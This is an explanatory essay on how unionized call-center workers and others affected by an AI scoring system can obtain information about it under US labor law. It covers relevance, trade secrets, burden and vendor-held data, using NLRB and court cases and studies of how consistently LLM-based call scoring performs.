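# How people affected by an AI system can get the information they need to challenge it

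## Who holds information about an AI system and who needs it

Organizations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score, schedule, discipline, insure and refuse people. Most of those people do not own the system and cannot inspect it. Someone who thinks a score is wrong may not know what data went into it, who chose the criteria, or even that software produced it. Several bodies of law give such people, or others acting for them, a claim to information: labor law, data protection law, rules on consulting workers, and court rules on gathering evidence. All of these claims can conflict with the interests of the company that built the system, which often has a commercial reason to keep its workings secret. US labor law has long dealt with this conflict. Since the 1930s, the National Labor Relations Board (the Board), which decides whether private employers and unions have broken federal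 labor law, has had to settle what information an employer must give a union and what it may withhold.

Suppose an insurance company employs 400 call center agents, who are represented by a union, and buys an AI service from a software company to score their calls. The insurer is the deployer, the organization that uses an AI system to make or inform decisions. The software company is the vendor, which often holds the technical details. The agents are the affected parties because the scores affect their work and they neither own nor control the system.

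Researchers at one such vendor, Observe.AI, describe how these services work in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, receives the transcript of a call and a list of questions, such as whether the agent greeted the customer. It answers each question yes or no, with a confidence figure from 0 to 100, and writes coaching notes. Human reviewers typically checked fewer than 5% of calls. Software can check far more, and the scores influence agents' pay and promotion.

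The verdicts are less consistent than their use suggests. The Observe.AI team took 3,000 real transcripts, changed details that shouldn't matter (the agent's name, a note about seniority, the warmth of an apology) and compared the results across 18 models. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no verdicts flipped. Some of these flips are probably noise rather than prejudice, but they can still lower an agent's score.

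### What there is to know

The agents might want nine kinds of information, and no single party is likely to have them all.

| Information | Usual holder | At the call center |
|---|---|---|
| That the system is in use | Deployer | Whether software, a supervisor or both scored a call |
| Purpose | Deployer | Coaching, pay, discipline or some mix |
| Inputs | Deployer and vendor | Recordings, transcripts and any personnel data that goes in with them |
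| Weightings | Deployer or vendor | How many points each question carries |
| Logs | Vendor, often with partial access for the deployer | Past transcripts, verdicts and confidence figures |
| Test results | Vendor | Error rates, and comparisons between groups of speakers |
| Vendor contract | Deployer and vendor | Price, secrecy terms, rights to data and audits |
| Source code | Vendor | The software that sends questions to the model and adds up the score |
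| Model weights | Vendor, an outside developer or the public | The learned numbers inside the language model |

Weightings are easy to confuse with model weights. A weighting is a choice somebody made about how much each part of a call counts, such as twenty points for checking the caller's identity and five for the greeting, and a manager could write it on a card. Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a language model acquires in training. The agent being scored would learn almost nothing about her score from reading them, but she would learn much more from the prompt, the written instructions that accompany each transcript.

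The vendor may not have the model weights. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), who work for the call-center software company Dialpad, compared 22 models in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks?* They rented some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which don't release the weights. Others were models anyone can download. An insurer that asks its vendor for the weights could learn that a third company has them or that they are already public.

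Knowing which model the vendor chose is useful in itself. In the Dialpad tests, accuracy on yes-or-no questions about call quality ranged from 73% for the weakest model to 88% for the strongest. Those figures need care because the team counted an answer as right when it matched a label already stored with the call, and how those labels were produced is undocumented. The team also published generic templates instead of its production prompts.

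A deployer can easily disclose what an AI system is used for, and that purpose matters a good deal to the people affected. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, reported in *AI and Job Quality* that some employers used automated call assessment only for coaching, while others fed it directly into performance evaluations. Workers who were being coached could put the feedback in context and use what made sense, but that context was often missing from evaluations.

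A deployer that says it does not know how the system works may be telling the truth. *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (OnLabor, 2026), by the Swedish union lawyer Sonia Bastigkeit Ericstam, explains that the European requirements for high-risk AI fall mainly on the company that provides the system, but that this company's design choices affect how well the employer can meet its own obligations. Employees are further removed from the provider and may not even know which inputs their employer uses.

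### Three aims and what each requires

To contest a decision is to dispute it before someone who can change it. People disagree about what else it involves. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analyzed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics principles. Respondents agreed that contesting protects individuals but disagreed about what it consists of.

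Lyons and her co-authors distinguish contesting from "recourse", some computer scientists' term for a person's ability to get a different output by changing the inputs. Recourse in this sense assumes the original decision was correct. If the insurer tells an agent to apologize more warmly next time, she has recourse. But if she replies that the transcript garbled her words, she is contesting the result, and she needs an explanation, a way to object and someone to review the objection.

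The Australian draft covered challenges to the "use or output" of an algorithm, but challenging its use is rather different from challenging its output. For the call center, it helps to separate three aims.

An agent who wants to correct one result, such as a lower score for ignoring a caller's concern, needs the recording, the transcript, the wording of the question, the verdict, and anything else the model received with the call. Those other inputs can change the verdict. When the Observe.AI team added an agent's past performance scores to the transcript, the flip rate reached 16.4%, so an agent with a poor record could lose a point on a call because of that record.

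The confidence figure would also help her, but the source code would not. On questions about quality and procedure, three of the models in the Dialpad tests were right 91–96% of the time when they gave their answer a probability of at least 90%, compared with roughly 85–88% overall. A verdict is weaker if the model gave it a low probability, and she could point this out.

People who challenge the system's validity dispute whether it measures what its owner thinks it measures, and whether it does so for everyone. Ameenah Salaam, secretary-treasurer of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), reported such complaints to the US Senate in her *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce* (2023). Union members said that call-monitoring tools failed to recognize certain pronunciations, and workers of color described bias in tools that are supposed to judge empathy.

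Evidence from one call cannot settle such a complaint. If a system is right 87% of the time and answers 200 questions about an agent in a month, she should expect about 26 wrong answers. She cannot tell from her own results whether the errors fall more heavily on agents with a particular accent. To find out, the union would need test results, an account of how the vendor decided which answers were correct, and a log sample (a selection of the system's recorded inputs and outputs) that covers many agents. It might also ask to run its own test calls.

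The union may instead want to bargain over how the system is used, since an employer can use even a perfectly accurate scorer to speed up the work or monitor every call. In a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 CWA call-center members, which the union conducted with Cornell and McMaster universities, most respondents said that automated feedback tools had a negative effect on their stress. Tools that helped them find product information were associated with higher job satisfaction. Because the union surveyed its own members, the results are weak evidence about call centers in general, but they suggest that workers object to particular uses of AI rather than to AI itself.

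Tony Barlow, a local vice president of CWA, told a congressional hearing in 2026 that call-center AI now automates scheduling, training and performance evaluation. CWA contracts already include terms that require notice of monitoring sessions, limit their number and reserve monitoring for coaching. To negotiate similar terms for the insurer's agents, the union needs to know the system's purpose, who sees the scores, how long the insurer keeps them, and what the insurer's contract with the vendor allows the vendor to do with the recordings. Knowing the system's error rates would strengthen the union's bargaining position, but it could negotiate without them.

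### Trade secrets and other reasons for secrecy

Congress set two conditions for a trade secret in *Definitions* (2021), a section of title 18 of the U.S. Code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily learn it by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, splits the test into three parts, the first of which is whether the information is actually secret.

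Marking information "confidential" does little to show that it is a trade secret. Source code often qualifies, and a prompt or scoring formula may too, but model weights that anyone can download do not. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are lawful, so a union would not obtain a scoring rule improperly merely by working it out from its members' own results.

The insurer's position is more awkward. Someone who holds a secret under a duty of confidence can commit misappropriation by disclosing it without the owner's consent. If the vendor shared its documentation in confidence, the insurer has a reason to hesitate even when it has nothing to hide, though that reason may not justify refusing a union.

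The basic argument for secrecy is that a vendor loses much of the benefit of spending years refining its prompts and tests if a competitor can read them in a grievance file.

Deployers may also worry about gaming, where people learn to satisfy the measure without doing the work better. The Observe.AI team tested for something close to this by replacing an ordinary "I understand" with a much more effusive apology while leaving the help given to the customer unchanged. This flipped roughly 8% of verdicts, averaged over the models. An agent who knew which wording scored better with her employer's model could use it to raise her score. But a union that doubted the system's validity would want to expose that same bias, so the risk of gaming is a poor reason to hide test results from everyone. It is an even weaker reason where the criterion describes good work, because agents who learn, for example,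 that a greeting earns a point will greet the customer.

Privacy interests belong to the customers and the other agents, not to the vendor. Call recordings can contain account details and family troubles, and the logs contain co-workers' scores. Dialpad's researchers worked with transcripts stripped of personal information. Even a file with no trade secrets may need the same editing before a union sees it.

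### The duty to bargain and the Truitt decision

Workers with a union can seek information through the National Labor Relations Act. Section 8(a)(5) makes it an unfair labor practice for an employer to refuse to bargain collectively with its employees' representative. Section 8(d) defines bargaining as meeting at reasonable times and conferring in good faith about wages, hours and other terms of employment, but it doesn't require either side to agree to a proposal or make a concession.

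The NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* states that, with some exceptions, an employer may not change working conditions until it has bargained to agreement or to an overall impasse. The employer also may not refuse or unreasonably delay providing relevant information that the union requests. Under the NLRB's *Collective bargaining* guidance, unions must likewise give employers relevant information.

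A union that is refused information files a charge with one of the NLRB's regional offices. The regional offices work under the General Counsel, who prosecutes cases and is independent of the Board members who decide them. According to the NLRB's *Investigate Charges*, the agency receives 20,000 to 30,000 charges a year, and a regional office typically takes 7 to 14 weeks to decide whether a charge has merit. If the office dismisses the charge, the union can appeal to the General Counsel's Office of Appeals. No court will review the outcome, so the General Counsel controls which disputes reach a judge.

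If the charge has merit, the office first tries to settle it. More than 90% of such cases settle at some point, according to the NLRB's *What We Do*. If the case doesn't settle, the regional director issues a complaint and an administrative law judge holds a hearing. The judge's order is only a recommendation, but it becomes the Board's order if neither side files objections, called exceptions. The judge's decision is not precedent for other cases unless the Board adopts it on review, according to the NLRB's *Administrative Law Judge Decisions*.

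The president nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them. The Board often decides cases in panels of three. A losing party can ask a federal court of appeals to review the Board's order, and the Board can ask the same court to enforce it. The final appeal is to the Supreme Court.

The sections of the National Labor Relations Act on the duty to bargain do not mention information. The U.S. Supreme Court inferred a duty to supply it from the words "good faith" in *NLRB v. Truitt Manufacturing Co.* (1956). A union had asked for a raise of 10 cents an hour, and the company answered that anything above 2½ cents would put it out of business. The union asked to have an accountant examine the books, and then asked for full information about the company's finances. The company refused both requests, saying the union had no legal right to the information.

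The Board found that the company had failed to bargain in good faith and ordered it to substantiate its claim. A court of appeals declined to enforce the order, and the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that bargaining in good faith requires honest claims. If inability to pay is important enough to raise in bargaining, he wrote, it is "important enough to require some sort of proof of its accuracy." An employer that keeps repeating the claim without trying to support it may therefore be bargaining in bad faith. The Board had taken much the same view since 1936.

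Black wrote that employees are not automatically entitled to proof whenever an employer says it cannot afford a raise, and that each case depends on its own facts. The Court did not decide how much information an employer must produce, because Truitt had not objected that the order was too broad or burdensome.

Justice Felix Frankfurter, joined by two colleagues, still thought the Board was wrong. He believed good faith should be judged from a party's whole conduct, and that the Board had turned one piece of evidence into a rule of law. Truitt had offered 2½ cents, kept meeting the union, and offered to discuss how its wages compared with those of its competitors. Frankfurter would have sent the case back.

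The same reasoning applies to the call center, up to a point. If the insurer tells the union that it cannot drop the scores from its pay decisions because they are accurate and objective, the union can ask for proof of that claim. But if the insurer installs the system and says nothing about its merits, the union must base its request on the information's relevance to its work representing the agents.

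## Relevance: when information must be given

Information is relevant if it helps the union negotiate for the agents or see that the insurer keeps to the contract.

### The test and its low threshold

Whether a union must justify its request depends first on what the information is about. Information about the bargaining unit, the group of employees the union represents, is presumed relevant if it concerns their pay, hours or other terms of employment. The union doesn't have to explain why it wants this information. The employer must provide it unless it can show that the information is irrelevant or that a weightier interest, such as confidentiality, justifies withholding it. Information about anything else, such as other workers, customers or suppliers, is not presumed relevant, and the union must show from the facts of the case why it needs it.

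In *Crozer-Chester Medical Center v. National Labor Relations Board* (2020), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out both rules. The presumption spares the two sides "potentially endless bickering" over information whose relevance ought to be obvious. It determines which side must address relevance first, but the same lenient standard of relevance applies with or without it.

That standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *NLRB v. Acme Industrial Co.* (1967). The Court called it a "discovery-type standard," after the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence that may bear on the case, before the case is decided. A union needs to show only that the information is probably relevant and would help it carry out its duties. Those duties include enforcing a contract as well as negotiating one, so the employer's obligation continues after the two sides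 sign.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied the standard generously in *Crowley Marine Services, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2000). The union represented workers who loaded oil barges in San Francisco. An oil company stopped using one of the barges, and a sister company's tanker, crewed by members of another union, took over the run. The barge company laid off a worker. The union filed a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer had broken the contract, and asked for a copy of an arbitration award about who should crew the tankers. The barge company replied that the crews of ocean-going ships did not concern barge workers.

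The court ordered the company to hand over the award. The union did not have to show that the award was certainly relevant, or that its grievance had merit, because it wanted the award in order to judge whether the grievance was worth pursuing. Requiring such proof would be circular, since a union would need the information to prove that it should have it. Early access can also make a hearing unnecessary if the facts favor the employer.

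Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She accepted that the threshold is low, but thought that a union asking for something outside its normal concerns must give its reason when it asks. The union's first letter had given no reason for wanting the award, and its explanation came four days after it had filed a charge with the NLRB.

The Fifth Circuit, whose territory includes Texas, takes a position closer to hers. In *Oncor Electric Delivery, L.L.C. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2021), it wrote that an employer's duty arises only if the union states a legitimate purpose at the time of the request. The union, which represented about 600 workers at a Dallas utility, complained that the company was assigning storm-damage assessments to employees outside the unit. The contract forbade this if it reduced the unit's work. The Board ordered the company to name those employees, but the court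 refused to enforce that part of the order. The company had never denied using them, so the only open question was whether unit workers had lost hours, and names would not help answer it. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its value as precedent, but it shows why it is useful to ask for information that helps answer the question in dispute.

A union that suspects that the insurer's system marks down certain accents can therefore ask for error rates before it can prove anything. The union would be wise to state its suspicion in the request and include objective support, such as several members' garbled transcripts.

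### A confidential contract: Crozer-Chester

The union may also want the insurer's contract with its vendor. The insurer will probably say that the contract is confidential and that most of it doesn't concern the union. Crozer, a Pennsylvania hospital network, said much the same about a different kind of contract.

In January 2016 Crozer wrote to its employees that Prospect Medical Holdings had agreed to buy it. The letter and an attached list of questions and answers described what the agreement would mean for jobs, pensions and services. Ten days later a nurses' union asked for the complete purchase agreement with every attachment, and said it would want to bargain over the effects of the sale. Crozer replied that the agreement was confidential and that not all of it was relevant, but offered to discuss producing the parts that affected employees. The union still wanted the whole agreement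 and filed charges.

The agreement was about a hundred pages long, with 77 exhibits and schedules, some on subjects far from nursing, such as tax and antitrust. An administrative law judge found that parts of it were relevant because they concerned where there would be work, whether there would be layoffs and whether the pension plan would be fully funded. He ordered Crozer to produce all of it, and the Board agreed by two votes to one.

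The Third Circuit upheld the finding that Crozer had broken the law. Some of the agreement was presumptively relevant because it dealt with union members' own terms of employment. The court said that even without the presumption, the union would not have had to explain its request, because Crozer should have known the reason for it. Crozer had told its whole workforce what the agreement would do, and its vice president of human resources, who had more than 35 years' experience, testified that the contents of such agreements are generally relevant to bargaining. By the same reasoning as in *Truitt*, the union was also entitled to check the letter against the agreement itself.

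Although the union asked for too much, it was still entitled to the relevant part. An employer that receives an overbroad request must supply what is relevant, identify what it is withholding and explain why. It may not withhold the relevant pages to pressure the union into settling for less. Crozer also could not rely on the agreement's secrecy clause, because two companies cannot use a contract to avoid a duty under federal law.

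But the court set aside the order to produce the whole agreement, because the union had never shown that all of it was relevant. The remedy for withholding relevant information is to hand it over, and requiring more than that would be punishment. By then the union had the main text, which Crozer had filed in a state court to get the sale approved, and two of the schedules. The court sent the case back so that the Board could decide which of the other attachments the union should get.

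Judge Bibas agreed about confidentiality and the remedy, but he thought that Crozer had done nothing wrong. He thought the union's argument was circular, because it said it needed the agreement because it was relevant, and then relied on that need to show relevance. He also feared that employers would learn to tell their workers nothing, since Crozer's letter had been used against the company, and that unions would demand everything every month and leave employers to do the sorting.

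The second fear seems overstated, because the union made an all-or-nothing demand and did not get everything. The first is partly justified, because an insurer that sends its agents a friendly Q&A about the new scoring system gives their union a stronger claim to see the vendor contract than an insurer that installs the system without announcing it.

The ruling probably entitles the union to the terms of that contract covering which calls the vendor scores, who sees the results, how long the vendor keeps recordings and whether the insurer may audit the system. The price is probably irrelevant unless the insurer has brought up costs in bargaining. However, the ruling concerned the sale of an employer, which puts every job in question, and the Third Circuit could cite a long line of cases in which unions had obtained sale agreements. A court might not assume that an experienced manager knows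 why a union wants a software contract, so the agents' union would be wise to list the terms it wants and say why.

### Project Nightingale

In at least one dispute, a union has asked for a contract that involves AI, and the outcome was much less favorable. Mackenzie Bouverat, a Harvard Law School student, described it on the blog OnLabor. Ascension, a large US hospital chain, was moving its patients' electronic records to Google's cloud under the internal name Project Nightingale. Google's AI analyzed the records and recommended changes in care, which the patient's physician had to approve. The Michigan Nurses Association was bargaining with one of Ascension's hospitals and requested four items:

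1. the names of unit employees whose own health information had gone to Google
2. copies of the release forms that asked members to allow the sharing of their personal data
3. the names of unit employees who might appear in patient charts that Google had received
4. the contract between Ascension and Google for sharing medical records.

The hospital refused the first three, saying that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, did not permit it to share patient information for the union's reasons. It also refused all four as irrelevant to wages, hours or other terms of employment.

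According to Bouverat, an advice memorandum from the NLRB's General Counsel accepted the relevance objection, reasoning that the hospital had no duty to answer the requests because they concerned matters outside its relationship with its employees. Her post attributes this conclusion to the Board, but a memorandum from the General Counsel is only advice about whether to bring a case, and the Board may disagree. The NLRB's *Advice Memos* page states that the agency must publish such memoranda when they direct the dismissal of a charge, and that the General Counsel may choose to publish others once a case has closed. Kevin Stawicki (2021), in *NLRB Memos Tackle Hiding Info From Unions, Protest Firings*, also described the Google dispute as the subject of an advice memo.

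The case appears to be number 07-CA-257612. The NLRB's docket page, *Ascension Borgess Hospital*, shows that on March 6, 2020, the Michigan Nurses Association charged the Kalamazoo hospital with refusing to furnish information. The agency approved the charge's withdrawal on January 29, 2021. The page doesn't mention Google, so the match is an inference from the union, the employer and the kind of charge. If the match is right, the dispute ended without a ruling from a judge or the Board.

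The General Counsel's view is easy to defend if the nurses were worried about privacy in general, because a nurse whose medical records went to Google was affected as a patient, not as an employee. Bouverat correctly objects that this leaves employees who think their employer's project is unethical with little recourse beyond open letters, but the duty to bargain covers terms of employment, and much corporate conduct falls outside it.

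The third item is harder to decide. Patient charts can record what nurses did and when. If the hospital or Google could have used the charts to assess nurses' work, the names and at least some terms of the contract would have concerned working conditions. Bouverat does not report that the union argued this. The nurses at Crozer had an easier case because their employer had announced that the contract dealt with their jobs.

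### When an employer must bargain over AI

Whether information is relevant to bargaining depends on what the employer must bargain over, which is disputed for AI. Labor law distinguishes some business decisions from their effects. Crozer could decide to sell its hospitals without bargaining, but it had to bargain over how the sale would affect its employees. An employer can argue that buying software is the same sort of decision. If that argument succeeded, the insurer could have AI score its calls without bargaining over that choice, and the union could negotiate only over the effects, such as whether a low score can lead to discipline.

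Bradford Kelley (2024), in *Belaboring the Algorithm*, reports that union leaders argue bargaining should determine whether new technology enters a workplace at all, as well as how to limit the disruption. They have a good reply to the employer's analogy, because a hospital sale is a transaction between companies that happens to affect workers, while the scoring system supervises workers by monitoring every call and grading the person who took it. This makes it hard to separate the decision to use the system from its effects. The reply is much weaker for software that deals only with customers.

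Kelley, a lawyer at Littler Mendelson, takes the employers' side on monitoring. In 2022 the NLRB's General Counsel proposed to presume a violation where an employer's surveillance and automated management, taken as a whole, would tend to keep a reasonable employee from organizing. Kelley objected that the proposal did not distinguish lawful from unlawful monitoring and overlooked legitimate purposes such as cybersecurity, safety and preventing harassment. His argument was about interference with organizing, but an employer could make the same points against a duty to negotiate before adopting a tool.

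Employers' lawyers also prepare for bargaining. *When AI Sets the Bargaining Table* (2026), a podcast by the law firm Jackson Lewis, offers employers advice from Marvin Kaplan, a former chair of the NLRB. Its introduction compares AI to other workplace automation and lists surveillance, bias and productivity measurement among employees' concerns.

A contract can settle in advance when an employer must give information. Kelley describes an agreement in which three large Las Vegas casinos must notify the Culinary Union before they introduce or modify technology, and must bargain over any technology that tracks workers or monitors their performance. Under the actors' union's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios, each studio meets the union twice a year and reports on its plans for AI. A union with such a clause has less need to win the argument about decisions and effects, because it can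 ask for information to check that the employer is following the clause.

Most problems arise when the contract is vague. In December 2024, the Board ruled in *Endurance Environmental Solutions* that an employer may change working conditions on its own only if the union has clearly and unmistakably waived its right to bargain, according to OnLabor's *December 15, 2024* news digest. Under that rule, a general clause about management's right to run the business would probably not let the insurer introduce scoring without talking to the union. The decision overturned a rule from the first Trump administration that gave employers more freedom, and a later Board could reverse it.

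### Three requests at the call center

Suppose the insurer suspends an agent because her average score has fallen below 70, and the union asks how many points each question carries. This is the easiest request the union could make, because it concerns the discipline of an employee in the unit. The Board decided a similar issue in 2023, in another case against Ascension Borgess Hospital. The hospital had discharged a nurse, and its notice referred to techniques from the Crisis Prevention Institute, but it failed to tell the union which techniques it meant or to supply a director's interpretation of the ones the nurse had used. According to the NLRB's summary of the decision (2023), the Board agreed that the union had shown this information was relevant and added that it was presumptively relevant in any case.

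The weightings play the same role in the agent's suspension. They are part of the standard that the insurer applied to her, and the union can hardly tell whether the suspension was fair without them. It should ask for the weightings in force on the dates of her calls, in case they have changed since. A request for the source code would be harder to justify, because the union can check the arithmetic from the questions, the verdicts and the points.

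The insurer also puts a chatbot on its website, and customers who get nowhere with it call the agents. Calls become longer and callers angrier. The union asks how often the chatbot is wrong, but the presumption does not help it here, because the accuracy of a customer service tool is not in itself a term of anyone's employment. The union needs some evidence that the chatbot's errors add to the agents' workload, such as members' notes of callers who had already received a wrong answer, or a rise in average call length since the launch.

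With that evidence, the union would have a good claim to the chatbot's error rates by topic and the number of chats that end in a call. Its claim to the training data would be weak because that data, like the names in *Oncor*, would not help answer the question in dispute. If the insurer has told agents that the chatbot will lighten their work, the union can also ask for the figures behind that statement. A request based only on harm to policyholders would probably fail, as the nurses' did, even if the agents care about customers who get bad advice.

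A tool the insurer is still evaluating is the hardest of these cases, partly because "evaluating" can mean several things. If a vendor is demonstrating its product on invented calls, the insurer can fairly say there is nothing to bargain about yet. *Crowley Marine* gives the insurer some support, because the court agreed with the company that the record did not justify the union's request as preparation for future contract talks. The union won only because it had possible grievances to assess.

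The union has a much stronger case for getting information if the insurer runs the tool on its agents' real calls. The insurer is then collecting information about how unit employees work, so the union can ask what it collects and who sees it, even if no score counts toward anything yet. Once the insurer has signed a contract and set a starting date, it is no longer evaluating the tool. Crozer called the nurses' request premature because regulators had not yet approved the sale, but the court treated the months before approval as a reason for the union to move quickly.

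A clause like the Las Vegas one would help the agents' union even at the trial stage. If the two sides disagreed about whether a three-week trial counts as introducing technology, the union could ask what the trial involves so that it could decide whether it has a grievance, as the barge workers' union did with the arbitration award.

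## Burden: breadth, cost and information held by a vendor

Even when the union asks for something relevant, the insurer may answer that the request is too broad, that it would cost too much, that the information does not exist, or that the vendor has it. Employers tend not to distinguish these answers, and a manager who writes "we can't provide that" could mean any of them. The differences matter because an employer should answer an overbroad request in part and negotiate over an expensive one, but if it lacks the information, it has to look for it and report what it found.

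### The duty to reply

The employer should promptly tell the union about any objection it has. The Board applied this rule about as broadly as it can in a dispute at IronTiger Logistics, a company that delivers new trucks to retailers. The drivers' union thought too many loads were going to a nonunion sister company and too few to its own members. In May 2010 it sent IronTiger ten requests for information. Seven concerned the sister company, and the other three asked for the driver, destination and mileage of more than 10,000 loads that IronTiger's drivers had already carried, along with customers' messages about those loads. IronTiger replied four and a half months later with two pages explaining why it would provide none of this information.

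An administrative law judge agreed that none of the information was relevant, and the union accepted the two pages as an adequate reply. In *IronTiger Logistics, Inc.* (2012), the NLRB nevertheless found the delay unlawful. The requests about IronTiger's own drivers were presumptively relevant, so the union could expect the information until the company told it otherwise. Member Brian Hayes dissented, arguing that an employer with no duty to hand over information could have no duty to write a letter about it, and that unions would use the rule to pester employers.

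In *IronTiger Logistics, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2016), Judge Silberman, writing for the D.C. Circuit, accepted the rule but doubted that it fit the facts. The company's lawyer had told the union's representative that he was asking for "a lot of bullshit." The representative replied, "Yes I am, but I need it," and didn't say why. The court told the Board to consider whether the union was harassing the company. According to Labor Relations Update's *NLRB Reverses Information Request Decision After Court Reverses Board Decision* (2018), the Board then dismissed the complaint because the union had conceded that the request was irrelevant a day after making it.

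It is unclear how much of the rule survives. The court expressly accepted a duty to answer presumptively relevant requests on time, but the Board wrote in 2018 that an employer's obligations begin with a request for relevant information. The insurer would still take a risk by ignoring a request for the scoring weightings, because it would later have to prove that they were irrelevant to an agent's suspension.

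### Overbroad requests

A union that doesn't know what information exists will often ask for too much. The employer must then supply the relevant part, as the Third Circuit held for the hospital network's sale agreement. In May 2026 the NLRB applied the same rule to ordinary personnel records in *OS-DB-JV-2, LLC*. The employer cleans and maintains veterans' hospitals in Puerto Rico. Its workers' first union contract took effect in June 2023, and in February 2024 the union asked for two years of work schedules and three years of payroll and leave records. The employer sent a few sentences about how leave worked, pointed to the contract, and asked why the union wanted records that predated it, but supplied no schedules or payroll records.

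The Board held that the older records were relevant. Past practice can establish terms that still apply and can help show whether the employer is following the new contract. In any case, the company's objection did not cover the records from the eight months since the contract took effect, which it had also withheld.

There is some limit on how far back a union's request for records can reach. The company relied on a 2022 decision in which an administrative law judge let an ambulance company withhold payroll records from 2006 to 2016 after it had handed over those from 2017 to 2021. That decision isn't precedent, and it didn't help the company much here because the company had produced nothing.

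The agents' union could use the Board's reasoning to ask for the scores that human reviewers gave in the year before the AI system arrived, which might show whether the software had made the standard harsher. A request for every recording since the call center opened would be too broad, but the insurer couldn't withhold last year's scores for that reason. If the insurer didn't understand what the union meant by "the algorithm," it would have to ask or supply whatever was clearly relevant.

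### Cost and who pays

Cost alone does not justify refusing to provide information. The Eleventh Circuit applied this rule in *United Parcel Service, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2024) to a union's request for the phone numbers or email addresses of seasonal delivery helpers in the New York area. The union suspected that UPS was paying the helpers from their first delivery rather than from when they reported for work. UPS replied that it kept no list of the contact details and that someone would have to copy them by hand from about 10,000 job applications.

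The court assumed that this was a major expense and still upheld the Board's rejection of the burden defense. An employer that objects to the cost must explain its concern and offer to work out a solution. UPS had not estimated the time or money involved, and it had suggested no alternative except asking the union to reduce the number of employees. An estimate would have been easy to make. At two minutes per application, the job would take one clerk about eight weeks. The opinion is unpublished, like the Fifth Circuit's in *Oncor*, but it relies on long-standing Board rules.

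The rule on who pays comes from *Food Employer Council*, which the NLRB's *Board Decisions* index dates to June 16, 1972. If compiling the information would be expensive, the employer and the union must bargain over who bears the cost. If they can't agree, the union may have access to the records and compile the information itself. The Sixth Circuit's *Goodyear Atomic Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* (1984) quotes a Board decision under which the employer pays for everything unless it clearly shows that the costs are substantial. The employer can show this during compliance proceedings, when the NLRB settles what an employer must do to obey an order. The court thought the two sides should be able to agree on what data the union reasonably needed and a cheap way to supply it.

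Access to the records works better for payroll ledgers than for call logs. A union representative can't browse recorded calls without seeing customers' account details, so the insurer would have to remove those details first, which also costs money. If the union wants 2,000 scored calls, removing the details at five minutes per call would take about 170 hours. The insurer could offer a random sample of 500 instead, or ask the union to share the cost. The union would have to discuss the offer, because the Board does not let a union ignore an employer's concerns once the employer has explained them and offered to cooperate.

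The union should check what a smaller sample can show. If it checks one verdict per call in a sample of 500 calls and finds that 13% are wrong, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. If a tenth of those calls came from agents with a particular accent, the margin for that group would be about 9 points, which is probably too wide to show bias. UPS failed partly because it never explained how a shorter list would have served the union's purpose, and an insurer that offers a small sample could have the same problem.

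### Information that does not exist

An employer can't hand over information it doesn't have, but it must make a reasonable search before saying so. The UPS union had also asked for all documents that showed when seasonal employees reported for work, "including but not limited to" three kinds of sign-in sheets and timesheets. UPS answered that it had none of those three. The Eleventh Circuit agreed with the Board that this was not enough, because UPS offered no evidence that it had looked for the other documents the request covered.

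The employer must also tell the union what it found. In the Puerto Rico case, the union had asked for records in Excel or a compatible format, and the company later objected that nobody had proved that it had them in that form. The Board replied that the General Counsel did not need to prove this. If the records did not exist, or existed only in another form, the company should have told the union.

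The NLRB's *Qwest Corporation* (2026) concerns a system much like the one at the call center. Qwest, a telephone and internet company, scores its technicians with a program called Link2Success, which compares how long their jobs take with a national average. A technician with a low score first talks with a manager, then receives a written warning after three months without improvement and is dismissed after three more. Technicians in Seattle complained that traffic and parking were lowering their scores, and a CWA local asked for documents showing how the program accounted for downtown parking.

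A manager replied that parking and traffic were part of a yearly average and that Qwest had no documents about them specifically. When the union pressed him, he checked with the Link2Success team and confirmed that nobody could break the average down. The analyst who ran the program testified that the times were "all lumped together" and that it would be "extremely difficult" to get to that level of detail. An administrative law judge relied on the analyst's testimony in ruling against Qwest, but the Board read the same testimony differently and dismissed this part of the case.

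"Extremely difficult" sounds more like an objection to the burden of producing the data than a statement that the data does not exist. The manager seems to have persuaded the Board by answering every question, going back to check, and never changing his account. But according to the judge, the union had also asked for the national average itself, and the job times behind it, in case that was all the program used. The Board did not discuss this request. Qwest would have found it harder to deny that those figures existed, since the program compared technicians with them.

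The agents' union could face the same difficulty. If it asks how many points the software took off for an accent, the insurer can truthfully answer that there is no such number, because the model returns only a yes or no and a confidence figure. The union could instead ask for the agents' verdicts and transcripts and make the comparison itself.

Qwest did less well on two other requests. The union asked about every failure of the technicians' dispatch app in July 2021. Qwest listed two dates, but the union official handling the request had personally had trouble with the app on eight others. The IT department recorded only systemwide outages, so it had no record of an outage on one technician's phone. A manager testified that he had told the official there were no further records, but the official did not recall hearing it. The Board sent the question back for a judge to decide whom to believe,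 which would have been unnecessary if the manager had told the official by email.

The other request was for a supervisors' handbook, which Qwest had withheld as "internal management work product." The Board ordered Qwest to supply the parts that explained how managers judged technicians' performance. If the insurer has given its supervisors a guide to interpreting the AI scores, this ruling gives the agents' union a strong claim to the relevant pages.

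### Information the vendor holds

The insurer may say that it has no logs because the vendor keeps them. Under the Board's rule in *Garcia Trucking Service* (2004), which the Eleventh Circuit quoted, an employer must supply the information it has and make a reasonable effort to get what it lacks. If that fails, it must explain and document why the information remains unavailable. So the insurer would have to ask the vendor for the logs rather than simply tell the union who has them.

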